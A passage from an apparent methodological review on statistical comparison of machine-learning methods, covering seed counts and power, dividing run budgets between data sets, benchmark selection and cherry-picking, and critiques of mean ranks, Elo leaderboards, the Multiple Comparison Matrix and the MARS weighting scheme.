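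*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) uses the same design to measure how much different data-handling mistakes inflate a score. It averages over five splits and three models, leaving eight differences for each type of mistake. The smallest possible one-sided p-value with eight differences is 0.0039, or 0.02 after correcting for five tests, so a consistent effect can still be significant.

The other sound design is to test across seeds and limit the claim to one data set. *GraphNetz*, the framework for neural networks on graph data, does this for four models on three collections of scientific papers linked by citations, with ten seeds each. GCN was significantly more accurate than Graph Transformer on two of the collections, by 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points, and significantly less accurate on the third, by 1.7 points. All three results had the smallest p-value that ten seeds allow. Each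 is good evidence about its own collection, but together they do not show which model is better in general.

The same framework then compared the four models across ten tasks from different fields, using averages over ten seeds. Their mean ranks ranged from 2.10 to 2.90. This gap of 0.80 was smaller than the critical difference of 1.48, so no pair differed significantly.

Reveron-Fonseca makes the same distinction in his formula for the variance of an average score. The test maps in his study correspond to data sets. The formula has one term for the seeds, one for how well particular seeds suit particular maps, and one for randomness in the evaluation. He adds a fourth term, for differences between maps, only if the claim is about new maps. When every agent plays the same fixed set of maps, those differences are the same for all agents and cancel in a comparison.

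When seeds are the sample, the same seed should give both methods the same conditions, but a programming error can prevent this. In the simulations of electric car charging by Moumni and colleagues, the agents and the simulated city shared one random number generator, and some agents drew more numbers than others. In 42 pairs of runs that were supposed to match, the number of cars always matched, but the pattern of station failures never did. Mismatched pairs add noise and reduce the test's power. The study already had little power, because seven seeds cannot give a p-value below the first Holm threshold for its 24 tests.

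### Evidence from studies with few runs

Having too few runs became a prominent problem in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error and training is slow. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that three to ten runs were usual. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets from those runs to see how much the published summary, the median score over games, would have varied. They estimated that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs. Two algorithms, DER and OTR, may rank in the opposite order from the one published scores suggested.

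Small numbers of runs also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's improvement over a competitor. As with mean ranks, noise that favours no algorithm can still shift a summary that is not a plain average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. The interquartile mean varies much less between small sets of runs.

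Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, studied improvements of one or two percentage points using three seeds. He trained image and text classifiers with and without small changes such as label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain. The data sets included CIFAR-10N, a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection with human labelling errors, and AG News, a collection of news headlines. For each seed he took the difference in accuracy, then computed a bootstrap interval by repeatedly resampling the three differences with replacement. He also ran a sign-flip test, which compares the mean difference with the means obtained from every possible assignment of signs to the differences, and a t-test that ignores the pairing by seed.

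| Data and change | Mean gain (points) | 95% interval | Paired p | Unpaired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and altered images | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and altered images | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
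| AG News, smoothing and dropped words | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

Du concludes that the unpaired test is too optimistic and that his procedure, which requires both an interval above zero and a paired p-value below 0.05, is a safer default. But with three pairs his procedure could not have found a difference, because the smallest p-value the sign-flip test can give is 0.25, the same as for the signed-rank test. The values of 0.24 in the table come from estimating the p-value by random sampling. Du says the procedure can detect moderate effects from five seeds on, but it needs at least six to reach a p-value below 0.05.

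The intervals err in the other direction, by excluding zero too often. When all three differences are positive, every average of values drawn from them is positive too, so the whole interval lies above zero. Three seeds give differences of the same sign a quarter of the time even when there is no real difference. We can't tell from the study whether the two significant t-tests were false alarms, because nobody knows the true gains. The control condition doesn't help, because it compared a model with an identical copy trained on the same seeds, which made all the differences exactly zero.

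Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, could check a five-seed result against one from more seeds. Their method trains a vision network on scenes it finds difficult, and they score the network by the worst error a long search can find. In estimating which way a surface faces, the average worst error was 27 degrees, against 37 to 51 degrees for four other training methods. With five seeds, the difference was significant against only one of the four. One bad seed, at 44 degrees, overlapped with the other methods' results.

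Nugent and Deng used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the runs of two methods together without pairing them. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, and five seeds can be enough for significance. To estimate the power, they resampled the observed scores, made the competitor's errors 1.5 times as large, and repeated the test 4,000 times. The test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. These estimates are rough because they rest on five scores per method. When they ran 15 new seeds, the average worst error was again 27 degrees, and the differences from all four competitors were significant, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Two of the 15 seeds had errors above 40 degrees, so the bad seed in the first study was not a fluke.

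The number of seeds needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. For two methods with a gap of Δ and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, a test at the 0.05 level with 80% power needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

seeds for each method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives 16 seeds for a gain of five points, 44 for three points and 99 for two. Those figures correspond to a σ of about five points. The earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and a σ of 0.5, also needs 99. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds and considers 30 comfortable, which would detect only gaps of about 1.25σ and 0.72σ respectively. Pairing by seed can reduce these numbers.

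Showing that two methods perform equally well takes many runs too. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed a study that had trained two methods twice each. Even if the methods were identical, two runs of each would have shown them to be within 0.01 AUC of each other only about 3% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 12 runs of each. Because a small pilot study can underestimate the noise, they suggest planning with the upper end of a confidence interval for the noise.

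### Dividing a fixed budget

A comparison across data sets does not need 99 runs per cell, because noise in different cells partly averages out. The researcher can often choose between running each classifier more often and adding data sets. Suppose that the true difference between A and B varies between data sets with variance σ_B², and that the difference between one run of A and one run of B varies around the true one with variance σ_W². With N data sets and n runs of each classifier on each, the variance of the average difference is

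(σ_B² + σ_W²/n)/N.

More runs per data set shrink only the second term of the variance, whereas more data sets shrink both. If the total number of runs of each classifier is fixed at M = N × n, the variance is (nσ_B² + σ_W²)/M, which is smallest when n = 1. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) derives this for prompts and repeated answers from a language model, and *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives it for variants of programming tasks.

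The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with an average gap of 0.2 points and a σ_W of 0.71. It assumes that the true gap varies across data sets with a standard deviation of 0.4. The second row gives the number of data sets that a signed-rank test needs for 80% power, using the approximation for normally distributed differences.

| Runs per data set | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
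| Data sets needed | 136 | 67 | 54 | 43 | 33 |
| Total runs of each classifier | 136 | 201 | 270 | 430 | – |

One run on each of 136 data sets is the cheapest design if runs are the only cost. Usually they are not, since the researcher must find and prepare each new data set and tune the classifiers on it. If adding a data set costs c_d and one run of both classifiers costs c_r, the best number of runs per data set is

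n = √((c_d/c_r) × (σ_W²/σ_B²)).

*The Implementation Lottery* traces this kind of calculation to the statistician William Cochran's 1977 work on sampling. In the example, five or six runs per data set are best if adding a data set takes as much effort as ten runs. If the researcher tunes both classifiers on each data set with a 200-trial search, 25 runs are best, because the final runs take little compute compared with the tuning.

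The formula is for the average difference in scores, so it needs scores that are comparable across data sets. With mean ranks, a single run per data set gives a biased result, as in the example with 20 narrow wins, and adding data sets does not remove the bias. With one run, the researcher also can't estimate the noise or say anything about an individual data set. Three to five runs are a reasonable compromise in the example, since they cut the number of data sets needed by at least half and take about one and a half to two times as many runs in total.

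Often there are no more data sets to add. More runs per data set then help until σ_W²/n is small compared with σ_B², and very little after that. With the gaps in this example, 80% power requires 33 data sets even with unlimited runs, so a researcher with 14 would have less than 80% power however many runs she did.

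## How the data sets and the models are chosen

A p-value from a test across data sets refers to a population of data sets. Both the p-value and power calculations assume that the data sets in the score table are a random sample from that population. But few researchers draw data sets at random. Most download a public collection that others have used for years.

### What a benchmark is a sample of

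The UCR archive of time series, for example, began as a small project. According to Dau and colleagues, who maintain it, Eamonn Keogh started it in 2002 for his own laboratory, with 16 data sets. At least a thousand published papers have since used it. The archive leans towards Keogh's interests, such as insects, anthropology and astronomy, and many of the data sets added in 2015 reflect those of Anthony Bagnall. Convenience also affected what went in, since anyone with a scanner or a camera can turn pictures of leaves or fish into time series, but Keogh had no access to a brain scanner. The archive is at best a sample of the problems for which academics can easily obtain data that they are free to share.

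A researcher could also treat the archive itself as the population. If she tests on every data set in it, the only uncertainty left is the noise in each score. She then needs a p-value across data sets only if she wants to make a claim about data sets outside the archive.

Careful curation makes the population easier to describe. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier benchmarks of tabular data and kept 51. They wanted real prediction tasks with 500 to 250,000 training rows, for which a random split into training and test data is appropriate. Another 68 data sets failed only the random-split criterion. The rejected data sets included at least 16 sets of handwritten character images, which people no longer classify with tabular models, and 118 that came from physics formulas. Only nine of the 72 data sets in the well-known OpenML-CC18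 suite met the criteria. The 51 are not a random sample of such tasks, since the curators had to leave out promising data sets from Kaggle, a competition site, because of their licences.

The split matters because it helps define the task. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same transaction records. One wants to find past frauds to investigate, so she can test on randomly chosen transactions. The other wants to block new frauds, so he must test on transactions later than those he trained on. On two data sets whose rows fall into groups, such as several rows per customer, a random split ranked the models quite differently from the appropriate split, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order.

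### Methods developed on the benchmark

In a classical experiment, scientists choose a hypothesis and then collect fresh data. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that in benchmark studies, researchers often try out algorithms and settings on a benchmark, keep those that do well, and then run the significance test on the same data sets. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues find it hard to think of a meaningful distribution from which the resulting scores could be an independent random sample, so they treat the p-value as only a description of the scores on the benchmark.

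The p-value describes the scores poorly because it depends on the number of data sets as well as on the size and consistency of the differences. If classifier A beats classifier B on 60% of the data sets, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.50 with 20 data sets and 0.006 with 200. The number of wins and the typical difference describe the scores better.

The objection is stronger when researchers developed A on the archive and B elsewhere, because the selection then favours A. If they developed both on the archive, the two biases partly cancel. Adding data sets to the archive also partly remedies the problem. The UCR archive grew from 85 to 128 data sets in 2018, and Henderson and Fulcher counted 143 single-variable problems in the related UEA/UCR repository in May 2026. The 43 data sets added in 2018 were new to most methods published before then, so comparing older methods on those alone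 is much closer to a test on fresh data.

### Related data sets

Some of the additions are closely related to data sets already in the archive. For the 2018 expansion, Dau and colleagues filmed two actors repeating gestures they had first recorded in 2003. They combined the old and new recordings to make three data sets that differ only in what the classifier must recognize. Another three data sets record the airway, arterial and venous pressure of the same 52 pigs. Two data sets about freezers have the same test set and differ only in the number of training examples.

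Tests across data sets count each data set as an independent observation, even when some are closely related. Suppose that 40 data sets are 20 pairs of closely related ones, and that classifier A either wins on both members of a pair or loses on both. The sign test requires 27 wins out of 40 for significance at the 0.05 level, which A reaches by winning 14 pairs. If A and B are equally good, one of them will win at least 14 pairs about 11.5% of the time, so the false alarm rate is more than twice the intended 5%.

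When several data sets come from the same source, the remedy is to keep one of them or to average their differences before running the test. Erickson and colleagues kept only one version of each data set and dropped those that repeated a task from the same source, such as the software series kc1 to kc3. In numerical optimization, *SELECTOR* (2022) also notes that the problem classes in the standard benchmark suites are highly correlated, and finds that statistical conclusions from one suite do not carry over to another.

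### How the choice of data sets changes the winner

A researcher can make almost any method look good by testing it on only part of a collection. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless method that deletes the first quarter of every time series before looking for its nearest neighbour. They picked 20 data sets on which this reduced the error. With 20 wins out of 20, the sign test and the signed-rank test would both give a p-value of about 0.000002. Of all 85 data sets then in the archive, the method reduced the error by at least one percentage point on only 19. On one of the others, its accuracy fell by 23 points.

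The p-value is misleading when the results influenced the choice of data sets, because the calculation assumes they did not. Readers usually cannot check whether they did. Dau and colleagues quote papers that used 11, 22 or 48 data sets from the UCR time series archive, but do not accuse anyone of cheating. For several years, users could download the data sets only after informally pledging to test on all of them. The maintainers now ask anyone who leaves some out to explain why, for example because the method is too slow for the large ones.

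The ranking of models can depend on which data sets are chosen, a problem that Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) named in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They averaged the scores of about 55 language models over every subset of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE suite. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models came first in at least one of them. The 70 choices also gave almost 60 different orders for the top three or the top five models.

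Forecasting papers typically use three to six data sets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how many models an author could present as the best by choosing which data sets to report. They ran 13 models on 13 data sets and, for each model, looked for the subsets on which it ranked highest. With three data sets, about 54% of the models could come first and 92% could make the top three. With four, 46% could come first and 77% could make the top three. With six, 77% could still make the top three. Going from three data sets to six reduced the risk of wrongly naming a model as the best by about 40%.

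These percentages are upper limits. Four data sets can be chosen from 13 in 715 ways, and a model counts as a possible winner if it ranks first in just one of them. An author who chose four data sets at random would be much less likely to rank a weak model first. ETS, a classical method based on exponential smoothing, ranked consistently well, while two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranged from first to last depending on the data set. Informer could come first with five chosen data sets, and TCN with six.

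Testing on every data set takes a lot of computing, so *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) studies how to pick a small subset that ranks the models in the same order as the full collection does. This is legitimate because the subset is chosen to match the full result, not to favour one model. But a subset that preserves the order of existing models may not rank a new kind of model correctly.

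### The "no free lunch" argument

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues have a broader objection to mean ranks. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem and state that the ranks of all algorithms will converge as the number of data sets increases. If this were true, all algorithms would have nearly the same mean rank on any sufficiently large benchmark.

The 1997 theorem is about algorithms that search for the best value of a function. In a related result by Wolpert about learning from examples, all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy on unseen examples, averaged with equal weight over every possible labelling of those examples. For instance, three unseen examples and two classes give eight possible labellings. Whatever a classifier predicts, it gets all three examples right under one labelling, two right under three, one right under three, and none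 right under one, so its average accuracy is exactly one half.

If all eight labellings have equal weight, any two classifiers beat each other equally often, so every loss rate is one half and every mean rank is (k+1)/2. But equal weights mean that the training examples carry no information about the unseen ones. Benchmarks contain problems that people chose because the classes seemed predictable, and Erickson and colleagues explicitly excluded tables in which the other columns do not predict the target. As the number of data sets grows, the mean ranks converge to their values in the population the data sets come from, which need not be equal.

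Mean ranks can stay far apart, as the published TabArena results show. Erickson and colleagues ranked 44 entries (16 models, most of them in three versions) on 51 data sets. If the entries were interchangeable, each mean rank would be near 22.5, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The actual mean ranks range from 8.5 to 42.8. A more varied collection might still narrow the gaps, since models have different strengths, but the size of that effect has to be measured and can't be derived from the theorem.

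### How a model family is represented

Many papers draw conclusions about model families, such as tree ensembles or neural networks. A family has no single score, so the researcher must decide which models represent it and with what settings. The simplest choice is to use a software package's default settings. The researcher can also tune each model by trying many settings and keeping the one that does best on held-out parts of the training data. A third option is to combine models trained with many of these settings into a weighted ensemble.

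Erickson and colleagues report all three. For most models, they tried the default configuration and 200 random ones, and scored each by eight-fold cross-validation within the training data. The table gives mean ranks among the 44 entries. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | Family | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 14.0 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
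| LightGBM | boosted trees | 24.8 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
| TabM | neural network | 17.8 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| RealMLP | neural network | 22.9 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| TorchMLP | neural network | 30.7 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| Random forest | tree ensemble | 33.1 | 27.2 | 25.0 |

CatBoost has the best mean rank of all models with default settings and after tuning, but two neural networks have the best mean ranks after ensembling. Whether trees are better than neural networks therefore depends on how much tuning and ensembling is done. The RealMLP ensemble also takes over 100 times as long per prediction as tuned CatBoost.

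Tuning one model but not the other can reverse a result. Tuned TorchMLP has a mean rank of 23.8, slightly better than the 24.8 of LightGBM with default settings, so an author who tuned only her own network would report that it beats LightGBM. If she treated both models equally, LightGBM would lead by about six places with default settings, 11 after tuning and nine after ensembling.

Equal treatment is hard to define. Running the 200 configurations took about 16 times as long for RealMLP as for LightGBM on the same type of processor, so a limit on computing time would have favoured LightGBM. The comparison also depends on the range of settings searched, and researchers usually know the good ranges best for their own methods. Erickson and colleagues chose many of the ranges in discussion with the models' authors.

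A family with many members has more chances to produce a winner. Suppose a researcher ranks 179 equally good classifiers on 121 data sets. Each mean rank would vary around 90 with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the classifiers' results varied independently, the best of 20 members of one family would be expected to have a mean rank about nine places better than that of another family's only member. Similar classifiers have correlated results, which makes the advantage smaller. The researcher can avoid this bias by selecting each family's representative from the training data alone, so that the selection becomes part of the learning algorithm.

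The number of models from one family also affects how models from other families compare, because each member adds to every rival's mean rank the fraction of data sets on which it beats that rival. Suppose model B beats model C on 60% of data sets, and any tree ensemble beats B on 70% and C on 60%. With one tree ensemble in the pool, B's mean rank is better than C's by 0.1. With two they are equal, and with five C's is better by 0.3. Including many tree ensembles therefore worsens the relative standing of models that do badly where trees do well.

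### The dispute over 179 classifiers

The best-known comparison of classifier families is *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014). It compares 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets, nearly all of them from the UCI repository, the most widely used public collection. It includes everything in UCI except the largest problems, so that its conclusions would not depend on a selection of data sets. However, including nearly all of UCI does not make the data sets representative of data from elsewhere.

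The best classifier, a random forest, reached on average 94.1% of the highest accuracy that any classifier achieved on each data set. A support vector machine (SVM) came second with 92.3%, and the difference was not significant. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues nevertheless called random forests clearly the best family, partly because three of the five best classifiers were random forests. Counting places in the top five favors families that appear in several versions, since a good algorithm that exists in three software packages can take three places.

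Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) replied with three criticisms in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* The first was that the study had no held-out test set. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues tuned the classifiers on examples that also appeared among the test examples, so the scores were too high. The bias should be largest for classifiers whose accuracy depends heavily on their settings. SVMs fit that description at least as well as random forests, so it is not obvious that a held-out test set would have narrowed the gap between them.

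The second criticism was that the study left out trials that ended in an error. If a classifier crashes on the hardest data sets and its average covers only the rest, crashing improves its score. A fair comparison uses only the data sets on which every classifier ran without error, or enters a poor score for each failure.

Wainberg and colleagues also noted that, by the study's own tests, random forests were not significantly more accurate than SVMs or neural networks. This undermines the claim of a clear winner, though random forests may still have been the best default choice on UCI data in 2014.

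### Trees, neural networks and pretrained models on tables

TabArena repeats this kind of comparison with a stricter protocol, and its maintainers keep adding models. Each score is an average over nine or 30 train-test splits, and tuning uses only the training part. Some of the models are pretrained on many other tables. These take a new training set as input and predict without further training.

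The main leaderboard combines the scores with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each data set counts as a match between every pair of models, and the ratings are fitted so that a model rated D points above another should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 400 Elo points means a 91% chance of winning. Elo ratings measure only wins, and when every model meets every other on every data set, they put the models in the same order as mean ranks do. All 44 entries in the published table follow this pattern. An Elo rating therefore depends on the pool of models in the same way as a mean rank.

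The leaderboard also reports harmonic mean rank and improvability. The harmonic mean rank is 1 divided by the average of 1/rank, and it favours specialists. A model that alternates between first and tenth across data sets has a harmonic mean rank of 1.8, while one that alternates between fifth and sixth has about 5.5, although their ordinary mean ranks are the same. A model's improvability on a data set is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than its own. All the entries below are tuned and ensembled.

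| Model | Elo | Mean rank | Harmonic mean rank | Data sets won | Improvability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1569 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 1 | 6.4 |
| TabM | 1552 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 4 | 6.7 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 2 | 8.3 |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.6 |
| TabPFNv2 | 1414 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 11 | 8.3 |

RealMLP has the best mean rank but wins on only one data set, while the pretrained TabPFNv2 wins on 11 of the 51 and has a much worse mean rank. This is mainly because TabPFNv2 accepts at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, so it could run on only 33 of the data sets. For the other 18, Erickson and colleagues used the score of a default random forest. If that forest ranks about as badly on those 18 as it does overall (33.1), TabPFNv2's mean rank on the other 33 must be about 5. It led a separate leaderboard for those 33 by a wide margin. Filling in a poor score stops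 a model from gaining by skipping data sets, but the mean rank then depends on how many data sets the model can run on as well as how accurate it is.

Erickson and colleagues also drew critical difference diagrams with the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. In each diagram, the leading models that did not differ significantly included both boosted trees and neural networks. With around 15 models and 51 data sets, two models' mean ranks must differ by about three places for the Nemenyi test to find a significant difference, so it could not have separated the leaders in the table above.

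Since then, the pretrained models have moved ahead. According to Codesota's benchmark-tracking page *Tabular Machine Learning*, the top four single models on version 0.1.4 of the TabArena leaderboard in 2026 were all pretrained. The best boosted trees were about 240 Elo points behind, which corresponds to losing about 80% of head-to-head comparisons. The TabArena team was still updating the leaderboard in August 2026.

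*Beyond IID*, from an overlapping team, shows how much this order depends on the choice of data sets. Its 142 data sets include tables with up to a million training rows, tasks that require predicting the future, and grouped tasks, in which the test data come from customers or hospitals not seen in training. Pretrained models lead on small tables and on those where a random split is appropriate. Tuned boosted trees and neural networks lead on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Across the full collection, at least one pretrained model was the best or level with the best on about 70% of the data sets, and other models clearly beat all the pretrained ones on the remaining 42.

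These figures have their own weaknesses. The significance of a win on a single data set is usually judged with a signed-rank test across train-test splits, but the splits overlap, so too many wins come out as significant. Choosing each family's best member after seeing the results also favours families with more members. The older models got only 25 random configurations each, compared with 200 in the original TabArena study, while the pretrained models got no tuning. The paper discloses that several members of the team also helped develop the pretrained models or RealMLP.

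Different kinds of data set also differ in more than one way. Of the data sets that involve predicting the future, 57% have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, so size may explain why pretrained models seemed weak on them. To separate the effects, the team fitted a linear model that predicts the rank of the best pretrained model on each data set from the data set's size, type of task, number of columns and kinds of feature. The only significant effects came from having more than 100,000 training rows and having grouped data.

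## The size of a difference

A mean rank depends on the order of the classifiers on each data set, not on the margins between them. A classifier that often wins by tiny margins can therefore get a good mean rank even if it sometimes loses badly. *MARS*, the May 2026 paper on taking account of magnitudes in ranks, gives an artificial example with 30 easy data sets and 10 hard ones.

| Classifier | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Mean accuracy | Mean rank |
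|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.948 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.951 | 0.400 | 0.813 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.952 | 0.350 | 0.802 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks reverse the order of the mean accuracies. The critical difference for three classifiers and 40 data sets is 0.52, so C is significantly better than A by the Nemenyi test, although its mean accuracy is 14.6 points lower. The signed-rank test finds no significant difference between them (p ≈ 0.45), because C's 30 small wins have the lowest ranks, which add up to 465, and its ten large losses have the highest, which add up to 355.

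Demšar discards margins because they may not be comparable between unrelated data sets, but that reason has little force here. C makes 4% fewer errors than A on the easy data sets and about 11 times as many on the hard ones, so A comes out ahead in relative errors as well as in accuracy points. Demšar also thinks that researchers probably prefer classifiers that behave well on as many problems as possible. A should win by that standard too, since it does well on all 40 data sets and C on only 30. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) lists the equal weight of all rank differences as a key drawback of the mean rank.

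An engineer who tests every model on her own data before using it could still sensibly try C first, because she would notice if it performed very badly. Someone who has to choose without testing would want A.

### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

The simplest remedy is to report the margins between classifiers. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues proposed the Multiple Comparison Matrix, a grid with one cell for each pair of classifiers. Each cell holds the mean difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected p-value of a signed-rank test. Their example compares five time-series classifiers on 108 data sets. The table lists four of the ten pairs, and the first classifier in each pair is the one in the matrix row.

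| Pair | Mean difference in accuracy | Wins / ties / losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0127 | 60 / 12 / 36 | 0.0149 |
| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0041 | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0033 | 51 / 21 / 36 | 0.0489 |
| ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 51 / 8 / 49 | 0.7452 |

The first cell shows that MultiROCKET is 1.27 percentage points more accurate than H-InceptionTime on average, and wins on 60 data sets, ties on 12 and loses on 36. The software colours the cell red because the row classifier has the higher mean, and prints it in bold because the p-value is below 0.05.

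The mean difference, the win/tie/loss count and the p-value can support different conclusions. ROCKET and H-InceptionTime each have 15 more wins than losses against InceptionTime. ROCKET has the larger mean advantage, but only H-InceptionTime's advantage, a third of a point, is significant. In the artificial example above, the cell for C against A would contain a mean difference of −0.146, a count of 30 / 0 / 10 and a p-value of 0.45, showing that C wins more often but is much worse on average.

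A full matrix for all 24 classifiers in the study would need 276 cells and 828 numbers. An author who proposes two new classifiers can shorten it by giving only those two a row, which leaves six cells in a comparison with three existing ones. The cells also don't show how the margins are spread across data sets, so a mean advantage of 1.27 points could come from modest gains on most of them or very large gains on a few.

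The matrix orders the classifiers by mean score, so adding or removing a classifier cannot reverse the order of two others. Unlike mean ranks, however, mean scores are meaningful only if scores are comparable across data sets. Suppose classifier A has error rates of 2% and 40% on two data sets, and B has 1% and 42%. A has the lower average error, 21% against 21.5%. But B halves the error on the first data set and raises it by only a twentieth on the second, so averaging the logarithms of the error rates would put B first. Geoffrey Webb, who later helped develop the matrix, raised the same doubt about averages in 2000.

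The order can also be fragile. ROCKET leads H-InceptionTime by an average of 0.0008, or less than nine percentage points in total over 108 data sets, so a change on a single data set could reverse their order.

Accuracy has the same range on every data set, but regression errors depend on each data set's units. *A Standardized Benchmark for Skeleton-Based Rehabilitation Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2025) uses the matrix to compare nine models on both classification and regression, and orders them by their averages in each case. If the regression data sets use different scales, the one with the largest errors will have the most influence on the order. Running times do not have this problem, because they are all in seconds and can be added. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) uses the matrix to compare the running times of clustering methods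 on 123 data sets, so the mean difference between two methods is the difference in their total running times divided by 123.

### Weighting ranks by margin

MARS keeps a single number for each classifier but multiplies each rank by a weight. On each data set, the weight is

w = (best score − worst score) / (own score − worst score).

The best classifier gets a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a classifier's score approaches the worst score. The formula would divide by zero for the worst classifier, so its weight is instead the largest weight among the others plus the largest jump between consecutive weights, or plus 1 if the others all have equal scores. A classifier's MARS score is its rank times its weight, averaged over the data sets, and lower is better.

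In the first of the paper's six scenarios, A beats B by a wide margin on 20 data sets and loses narrowly on another 20.

| Classifier | Accuracy, data sets 1–20 | Rank × weight | Accuracy, data sets 21–40 | Rank × weight | MARS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.94 | 2 × 1.016 = 2.03 | 1.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 × 3.25 = 6.50 | 0.95 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 3 × 5.50 = 16.50 | 0.30 | 3 × 1.031 = 3.09 | 9.80 |

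B's weight on the first 20 data sets is 0.65/0.20 = 3.25, and C's is 3.25 + 2.25 = 5.5. A and B have the same ordinary mean rank, 1.5, but A is well ahead under MARS.

The weights depend on the best and worst scores in the pool, so adding or removing a classifier can change them. If we remove C, the loser on each data set is also the worst classifier, so its weight is always 2 and its weighted rank is always 4. A and B then tie at 2.5, because with two classifiers the MARS score does not depend on the margins. Removing C can also reverse the order of A and B. If A had won on 19 data sets and B on 21, by the same margins as before, A would lead by 1.54 to 3.61 with C in the pool, but B would lead by 2.43 to 2.58 without it.

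A weak classifier can also change the scores greatly. In the paper's second scenario, A scores 0.10 on ten of the 40 data sets and C scores 0.08. A's weight there is 0.87/0.02 = 43.5, its weighted rank is 87, and its MARS score is 22.5. If C had scored zero on those ten data sets, A's weighted rank would have been 19 and its MARS score 5.5, with no change in A's own results. The paper's claim that MARS is robust against a few anomalous scores is hard to accept, because even one data set out of 40 with A at 0.10 and C at 0.08 would raise A's MARS score from 1 to 3.15.

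*MARS* calls A and B in the first scenario "statistically indistinguishable" under standard rank analysis, and names Holm-corrected signed-rank tests as the standard it compares against. The mean-ranks test does fail to separate A and B, because their mean ranks are equal. But the signed-rank test separates them on the listed averages. As in the earlier example with 40 data sets, A's wins are the larger differences, and the p-value is again about 0.007. Both comparisons with C have smaller p-values, so the Holm threshold for A and B is 0.05 and the difference is significant.

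MARS also multiplies the critical difference by the standard deviation of the weighted ranks and divides it by that of the ordinary ranks. On the listed averages, the standard deviation is 5.46 for the 120 weighted ranks and 0.82 for the ordinary ranks, so the critical difference grows from 0.52 to 3.50. The gap between A and B is 2.23, so by the paper's own formula the difference is not significant under MARS, although it is under the signed-rank test.

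A more realistic scenario has the same problem. It has eight simulated methods, 40 data sets and two kinds of noise. One has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is shared by all the methods on a data set. The other has a standard deviation of 0.02 and is separate for each method. Method A has a base accuracy of 0.92 and method D has 0.85. Ordinary rank analysis finds them significantly different and MARS does not. The paper defends the MARS result by arguing that noise could reverse their order. But the shared noise cancels when A and D are compared on the same data set, so their difference there has a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.028. D would beat A on fewer than one data set in a hundred, and over 40 data sets the average difference is more than 15 standard errors from zero.

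### Scores relative to each problem

Henderson and Fulcher put margins on a common scale in their August 2026 study. They compared six software libraries that turn a time series into a list of summary statistics, or features, and trained the same type of classifier on the output of each. They tested the libraries on 124 problems, with 30 train–test splits of each. Their normalised performance score for a library on a problem is

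(its mean accuracy − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies of all six libraries over all the splits of that problem.

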